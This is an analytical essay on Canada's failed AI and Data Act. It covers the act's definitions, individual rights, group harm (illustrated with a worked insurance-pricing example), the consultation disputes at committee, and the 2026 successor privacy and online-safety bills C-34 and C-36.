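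The list addressed the complaint that nobody knew what "high-impact" meant. The Dais and the McGill centre called it a step in the right direction but worried that it was now too specific and might miss financial services and immigration. The concern about financial services looks exaggerated, since the class on services would probably have included loans and insurance policies. Immigration is a better example of a possible gap, because the class on administrative bodies would cover a tribunal hearing a refugee claim but less clearly an officer deciding on a visa.

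The two centres' best objection was to systems that supposedly read a person's state of mind. They cited research dismissing such systems as pseudoscience, and argued that the government should prohibit them rather than manage their risks. Managing risk makes sense only if some version of the product works. The amendments partly addressed this by requiring companies to ensure that a high-impact system was "performing reliably and as intended" before releasing it. A system that cannot do what its maker claims would fail that test. But the details depended on regulations, and companies would have been the first to judge their own products, so a ban would have been simpler to enforce.

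### Children and individual rights

In their 2022 report, Tessono and colleagues asked for special status for everyone under 18, with a high level of protection by default, especially against commercial use of their data. They pointed to the United Kingdom's Age Appropriate Design Code, which requires designers of services that children are likely to use to make the child's best interests a primary consideration. As a reason for acting, they noted that Facebook had let advertisers target 13-year-olds with ads for alcohol, drugs and extreme weight loss. ISED mentioned social media's psychological effect on children when it explained the class on online content, but its AIDA amendments gave children no separate status.

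The report also recommended two rights for everyone. A right to object would let people refuse automated processing of their data, and a right to appeal would let them contest a decision afterwards. AIDA gave individuals neither right. Under the CPPA, as Charland and colleagues describe, a person could ask for an explanation if an automated system made a prediction or decision that had a significant impact on them. The explanation would cover the type of information the company had used, where it came from and the main reasons for the prediction or decision. The CPPA included no express right to have a human intervene.

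A driver with an unexpectedly high insurance quote could therefore have learned that her postal code had raised it. She could have corrected the postal code if it was wrong, but the CPPA gave her no way to make the insurer reconsider a quote based on the right one. The report does not explain who would hear an appeal or on what grounds it could succeed. Without such grounds, a person reviewing the quote might only confirm it.

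Federal departments were under stricter rules on notice and recourse than the companies AIDA would have regulated. At a hearing transcribed on openparliament.ca, Sébastien Lemire, a Bloc Québécois member of INDU, noted that the Directive required both and asked Ashley Casovan, who had led its development, whether AIDA should too.

### Harm to groups

The driver's quote also illustrates a problem that an individual right of appeal would not solve, which Tessono and colleagues discussed in an appendix to the 2022 report. Banks and insurers historically refused or overcharged customers in certain neighbourhoods, often Black ones, a practice known as redlining. Redlining and segregation are why the postal codes Malik mentioned to the committee correlate with race. Postal codes can also indicate deprived areas, where people more often have the accidents or losses that insurers pay for.

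Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 drivers in each of two neighbourhoods. Black drivers number 1,000 in Northside and 7,000 in Southside. Claims average $1,200 a year per driver in Northside and $1,500 in Southside, and the insurer's model sets premiums at those amounts. Black drivers then pay an average of $1,462.50 a year and everyone else $1,275, a gap of $187.50.

That gap does not appear on any individual bill, because a Black driver in Southside pays the same as her white neighbour and a Black driver in Northside pays the lower price. The Southside driver pays $300 more than a Northside driver, which might count as economic loss under AIDA's definition of harm, but the amount is small and has an ordinary explanation. Southside as a whole pays an extra $3 million a year. AIDA defined harm by what happened to an individual, so it gave the insurer no reason to add up the 10,000 losses or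 compare them by race.

AIDA's duty to mitigate the risk of biased output in high-impact systems came closer to covering this case. The definition included output that discriminated "indirectly", so using a postal code as a proxy for race could have counted. But the difference in treatment had to be "in relation to an individual" and "without justification", and the insurer would answer that drivers in Southside make more expensive claims.

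In the appendix, the six authors asked whether a model's output is biased if it accurately reflects an unfair society. They left the question unresolved, but thought it was a moral decision and asked who should make it. Their formal recommendations did not mention group harm. In 2023, the two research centres added it when they asked Parliament to extend AIDA to harms to "population groups or communities". They noted that the Directive already considered effects on communities.

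The International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group supplied wording for the change, based on a proposal by the Women's Legal Education and Action Fund. It would have expanded the definition of harm to include physical, psychological and economic harm to any "identifiable group", as well as damage to collectively owned property and public spaces. Under that definition, the insurer would have had to consider the total cost to Black drivers or to Southside.

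Someone would still have to prove that a group was harmed. The driver can see her own premium but not the other 19,999. The insurer has all the premiums but has never recorded race, so it would have to ask its customers or estimate from census figures, which describe neighbourhoods rather than policyholders. A regulator would then have to work out how much of any gap in premiums came from traffic or theft, and whether those were acceptable reasons. It would also have to choose which groups to compare, because with enough groups, some will show a gap by chance. Participants in the 2023 roundtable accepted that harm to a group could be hard to establish, but thought the historical evidence of such harm was too clear to ignore.

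Tessono and co-authors also wanted the law to consider climate disinformation, the energy use of data centres and the working conditions of content moderators abroad. These problems are real, but an insurer can measure what its own customers pay far more easily than its contribution to any of these problems. A rule on group harm would have been easier to enforce if it covered only the people a system makes decisions about.

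The government's 2023 amendments partly addressed harm to groups. ISED cited redlining as a reason to include decisions about services among the high-impact classes. Cabinet would have had to consider effects on "the economy or any other aspect of Canadian society" when changing the list of classes. But the amended text prepared by Austin and colleagues shows that the definition of harm stayed the same. A company releasing a high-impact system would have had to assess its "adverse impacts", which could include the effect on Southside, but it would have had to reduce only the risks of harm and biased output, both of which still concerned individuals.

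The data never included race, so removing it would not help. The appendix suggests that in some cases society should share a risk, as Canada does with public health insurance, instead of pricing it person by person. If the insurer charged all 20,000 drivers $1,350, it would collect the same $27 million and the racial gap would disappear. Drivers in Southside would pay $150 less, and drivers in Northside, including the 1,000 Black drivers, would pay $150 more. Under AIDA, the insurer would have first decided whether to charge everyone the same price, and a regulator or court could have changed that decision only by finding that the higher price in Southside was "without justification".

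## Public consultation, the committee hearings and the bills of 2026

The public had no say in AIDA before the government introduced it, and this was the first complaint in the 2022 report.

### The complaint and the remedies

The government gave no notice that its new privacy bill would also contain an AI act. The 2021 federal budget and the minister's mandate letter had mentioned a data commissioner, but neither described the law the commissioner would enforce. Tessono and colleagues knew of one consultation, with the government's own AI advisory council. Nobody had published an account of how the consultation worked or what the council's members said.

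ISED had recently consulted the public on a national quantum strategy and on bankruptcy rules, but not on AIDA. The lack of consultation mattered more for AIDA than it would have for a more detailed bill, because AIDA left most of its content to regulations and let the minister decide whom to consult about them. Federal departments usually publish draft regulations for comment, so the public would probably have had a chance to respond, but only after Parliament had settled who enforced the rules.

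The six authors asked ISED to hold a series of formal consultations with researchers, lawyers, community advocates and groups representing marginalized people. They also asked it to publish its Gender-based Analysis Plus of AIDA, the assessment federal departments make of how a policy would affect different groups. Publishing it would have taken almost no work and would have let outsiders check whether officials had thought about bias before writing the bill.

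The report repeated an argument by the journalist Erica Ifill, who linked the lack of consultation with marginalized people to AIDA's failure to acknowledge systemic bias in AI. The link is plausible, but neither Ifill nor the report gave an example of a law that consultation had improved.

At the 102nd meeting of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, Bianca Wylie, who had designed public consultations for governments, argued that AI raises different problems in a hospital than in a restaurant or a day care, and that the people who work in those places had never been included in the discussions. She expected that AIDA would not withstand public scrutiny and told members to remove it from the bill.

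Testimony at the previous meeting illustrates her point. Adrian Schauer, who runs a home-care software company, said a model might learn that left-handed people can manage with a bit less home care, although nobody had programmed it to look for that. He thought developers should answer for their choice of training data, and the organization using the tool for how it allocates care. That advice could have helped a drafter assign duties, but Schauer had an obvious interest in how they were divided, and a home-care patient might have divided them differently.

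### Recurring reviews and the Assembly of First Nations

By February 2024 it was too late to consult anyone before drafting the bill, so Tessono proposed writing consultation into the act. A parliamentary committee would review AIDA and hold public hearings every year or every few years, starting one year after the act came into force. The minister would have to respond within 90 days. The response would have to include changes to the law and regulations that addressed the problems the committee found.

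The deadline would have made these reviews harder to ignore than AIDA's optional advisory committee. But a parliamentary committee cannot amend a statute by itself, and a minister who disagreed with it could have met the deadline by making only minor changes. Hearings also favour organizations that can pay someone to follow a bill and write a brief. Tessono's reviews would have worked best alongside the consultations she and her co-authors had requested in 2022, which were meant to seek out people who don't normally appear before committees.

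Tessono also told members about an objection from the Assembly of First Nations. The federal government's action plan under its United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples Act had committed it to federal laws "developed in consultation and cooperation with Indigenous peoples", but the government held no such consultation on AIDA. This objection is stronger than the general complaint because the government had already made the commitment. Later hearings could not have repaired the breach, since the commitment covered how the government develops a law.

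Two weeks after she testified, Tessono signed OpenMedia's *AIDA Priority Recommendations Package* (2024) with three organizations and several other individuals. One of them, Concordia University professor Fenwick McKelvey, signed "reluctantly", citing the Assembly's concerns and a flawed committee process. He had reason to hesitate, because proposing amendments could improve the bill but also helped advance a process that many critics thought the government should restart.

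### The government's 300 meetings

Champagne answered that he had consulted widely, citing 300 consultations, and gave the committee a list when members asked for it. At the 102nd meeting, one member objected that the consultations had taken place after the minister tabled the bill. By that member's count, 216 were with businesses, mostly large ones, and 28 were with academics. *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*, an academic paper on AIDA's failure, describes more than 300 invitation-only meetings on the whole of Bill C-27 and cites a count of nine with civil society. If both counts are right, businesses had about 72% of the meetings and civil society about 3%.

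The meetings had some value, since people can comment more usefully on a text than on an idea, and the government proposed substantial amendments in November 2023. It had also held 30 roundtables with 580 participants in 2018, but those were about digital policy in general and came four years before AIDA. The number of meetings doesn't show how much weight officials gave to each one. The meetings were also closed, so the public couldn't tell who had asked for which amendment, and the Assembly's objection still stood.

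The better argument against starting over was that it would take time. Jennifer Quaid, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told the committee that "delay is just not an option" and suggested improvements it could make before passing the bill. Alexandre Shee, an executive at an AI company, also wanted the bill passed, with significant amendments. But more than 25 organizations, experts and academics signed an open letter asking for a full public consultation and a new draft. According to OpenMedia's *Advocates urge full public consultation on controversial AI legislation* (2023), they wanted Parliament to begin by separating AIDA from the privacy parts of the bill. Their letter came after the minister proposed 38 pages of amendments midway through the hearings.

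Skipping consultation saved no time. The 2018 roundtables took four months, while Bill C-27 spent more than 20 months at INDU and never left committee. A consultation on AIDA might not have produced agreement, since the critics wanted very different things. Jérémie Harris of the AI safety company Gladstone AI, for example, asked the committee to ban developing models above a certain level of computing power until their developers could prove that the models lacked dangerous capabilities. But the government would have learned about these disagreements before it had a bill to defend.

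### The report at the committee

On 5 December 2023, Ifill told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that the commissioner "is not afforded the powers to enforce AIDA in an independent manner". The 2022 report contains the same words, and her explanation of why public consultations matter also matches it almost exactly. She didn't name the report in her opening statement. Tessono and co-authors had themselves quoted Ifill in the report, with credit, on the lack of consultation.

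At the next meeting, Ana Brandusescu, who researches AI governance at McGill University, told members that there had been no demonstrable public consultation on AIDA and credited "Christelle Tessono and many others" with raising the problem. She and Renee Sieber, an expert on public participation, had submitted a brief asking for several departments to redraft AIDA outside ISED. Tessono and Malik presented their own arguments in February 2024.

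The committee heard the report's arguments from at least four people, two of whom had written it. That doesn't establish that the report changed the bill. The committee received the government's main concessions, on the commissioner's powers and the definition of AI, on 28 November 2023, before any of the four spoke. The report was a year old by then and may have contributed, but other critics had made the same points. Quaid, a specialist in competition law, also wanted independent enforcement, but she suggested an agency similar to the Competition Bureau, which was not among the report's three options. The clearest evidence of the 2022 report's influence is in what other critics said.

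### The end of Bill C-27

Bill C-27 died on 6 January 2025, when Parliament was prorogued, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. Prorogation ends a parliamentary session and any government bills not yet passed. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had asked for it as he announced his resignation. The proposed privacy act and tribunal died along with AIDA.

*Missed opportunities in AI regulation* argues that AIDA's omissions, including the lack of consultation and of independent oversight, led to extensive criticism, then to delays and finally to the bill's downfall. The paper sets out the same four problems as Brandusescu and Sieber's brief, so it is partly a critic's case that their own objections were correct.

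Criticism explains the bill's delay better than its failure, since prorogation would have ended even a popular bill still in committee. But a bill with a clearer text and fewer opponents would have had a better chance of passing in the two and a half years available. Combining AIDA with privacy reform made the failure worse, because Canada lost both.

### A new commission

Mark Carney's government returned to these subjects in June 2026 with two bills. *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), the Safe Social Media Act, had its first reading on 10 June. It would create a Digital Safety Commission to regulate social media, chatbots and some other online services. Bill C-36, which followed on 15 June, would replace the federal privacy rules for companies and rename the commission the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission. Cabinet would appoint the commission's five full-time members.

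One member, the Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner, would take over much of the Privacy Commissioner's work on private companies, including complaints and audits, according to the Department of Justice's *Bill C-36* (2026). The OPC would still oversee how the federal government handles personal information.

Neither bill is a new AIDA, but both can be measured against what the researchers wanted from it.

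| | What the researchers wanted | Bill C-34 | Bill C-36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the regulator | Parliament in 2022, cabinet by 2024 | Cabinet | Cabinet |
| Complaints to the regulator | Yes, from 2023 | Yes, about intimate images shared without consent and content that sexually victimizes children | Yes, about personal information |
| AI covered | AI systems generally, with bans on some uses | Chatbots, and labels for synthetic content on social media | Automated decisions that use personal information |
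| The government's own use of AI | Yes | No | No |

C-36 would meet Tessono's 2024 request on how the regulator is appointed, but not the request in the 2022 report. In 2022, Tessono and co-authors asked for an agent of Parliament and named the OPC, which is one, as a possible regulator. By that standard, C-36 takes power away from the right kind of office. On the blog privacylawyer.ca (2026), a Canadian privacy lawyer treats the OPC's loss of this role as the bill's most significant structural change. In 2024, Tessono asked for a cabinet appointment, which the new commissioner would have.

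The old conflict of interest has also returned. According to OpenMedia's *Fix Bill C-36*, the commission would report to Evan Solomon, the AI minister, who is also responsible for attracting foreign investment in AI. OpenMedia calls the change a downgrade in independent oversight. Schuler's *OpenMedia to CHPC* reports that in November 2026 OpenMedia also urged MPs studying C-34 to strengthen the commission's independence. The new commissioner would still be in a better position than AIDA's, because C-36 assigns investigations, orders and penalties directly to the commissioner.

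The government's case for a single regulator is that privacy and online safety overlap. Officials briefing reporters gave the example of children's data, according to Unpublished. A rule that makes a platform design its service for a child's age may also limit what the platform can collect about that child, and one regulator could deal with both problems in one investigation. Tessono and co-authors made a similar argument in 2022 for a shared tribunal on privacy and AI. The overlap is a good reason for the two kinds of regulator to work closely together, but it doesn't explain why cabinet rather than Parliament should choose the person in charge of privacy.

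### Powers and penalties

The new commissioner could demand records, enter business premises and issue a notice containing orders and a penalty. According to Fasken (2026), either the company or the person who complained could ask the commission to review the commissioner's decision. Some decisions could then go to the Federal Court.

This gives the regulator most of the enforcement powers that Tessono wanted in 2024, but for privacy law rather than AI. It also drops the separate tribunal proposed in Bill C-27. The commissioner would belong to the commission that reviews penalties, and a company might doubt that the other members would readily overrule a colleague, so the appeal to a court is important. Complainants could also challenge a decision in the company's favour.

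According to Insurance Business' *New federal privacy bill imposes penalties and data duties on insurers*, the commissioner could impose a penalty of up to $10 million or 3% of gross global revenue, whichever is greater, for the contraventions found in one investigation. The privacy act of 2022 had the same ceiling. A company that knowingly broke certain provisions would commit an offence and could be fined up to $25 million or 5% of revenue.

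People could also sue for damages once the commissioner or the Federal Court had found a contravention, or after a conviction. Quaid had raised the idea of private lawsuits when she testified on AIDA, which relied entirely on the state for enforcement. But cabinet would decide when C-36 takes effect, and the government has long delayed the right to sue under the anti-spam law, so the new right is worth less than it appears.

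### What happened to AI regulation

C-36 contains no successor to AIDA. DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36* connects this to the government's national strategy, *AI for All*, which favours targeted laws over a general AI act. The signatories of the 2023 letter had wanted Parliament to separate AI from privacy so that AI could receive proper attention, but the separation came without an AI bill.

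The targeted approach has advantages. A chatbot company can see from C-34 that it must reduce the risk of its product giving users harmful content and have measures for intervening in a crisis. AIDA's first text was much less clear about what companies would have to do. A narrower law also gives a new regulator a more manageable job, but AI systems outside the targeted areas get little attention.

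The insurer from the earlier example would be in one of those gaps. According to WeirFoulds' *Bill C-36 and the future of Canada's federal private sector privacy law*, C-36 would require companies to explain an automated decision if it could have "a legal or similarly significant effect" on someone, and to describe their use of such systems in their privacy policies. A driver in Southside could then probably learn that her postal code had raised her premium. But neither bill includes a replacement for AIDA's duty to assess and reduce the risk of biased output, so the insurer would have no new duty to compare what Black drivers and other drivers pay. Human rights law would still apply, but someone would have to bring a case.

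### Consultation in 2026

The government handled consultation somewhat better this time. In October 2025 it had asked the public about its national AI strategy, though the questions covered AI policy broadly and not the text of either bill. On 15 October 2026 the Liberal MP Vince Gasparro hosted a government roundtable on C-34 in Toronto. Ahmed (2026), in *MP Vince Gasparro leads roundtable on Bill C-34*, lists youth advocates, school board candidates, police and academic experts among the participants. Including young people, whom the bill would affect most, addresses part of the 2022 complaint. But the roundtable took place four months after the government tabled the bill, too late to shape the first draft, though it could still lead to amendments.

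C-34 also leaves important matters for later, as AIDA did. For instance, the minimum age for social media accounts would depend on regulations. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Geist (2026) counts dozens of key issues that the bill leaves open, and finds implausible one MP's claim that settling them would have taken 1,500 pages. C-36 does give the commission a continuing role in consultations. If Parliament passes both bills, much will depend on whether the government and the commission seek out the people affected before settling the details.

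By early December 2026, C-34 was before the House of Commons heritage committee, which had planned at least 16 hours of hearings. *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (howardalaw, 2026) reports that Marc Miller, the culture minister, had defended the bill there the week before. C-36 was awaiting second-reading debate in the summer (Parliament of Canada, *C-36*, 2026), and in September *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (Rijo, 2026) said its fate depended on the fall session. The commission that would replace the OPC in enforcing C-36 did not yet exist, because it depends on C-34.
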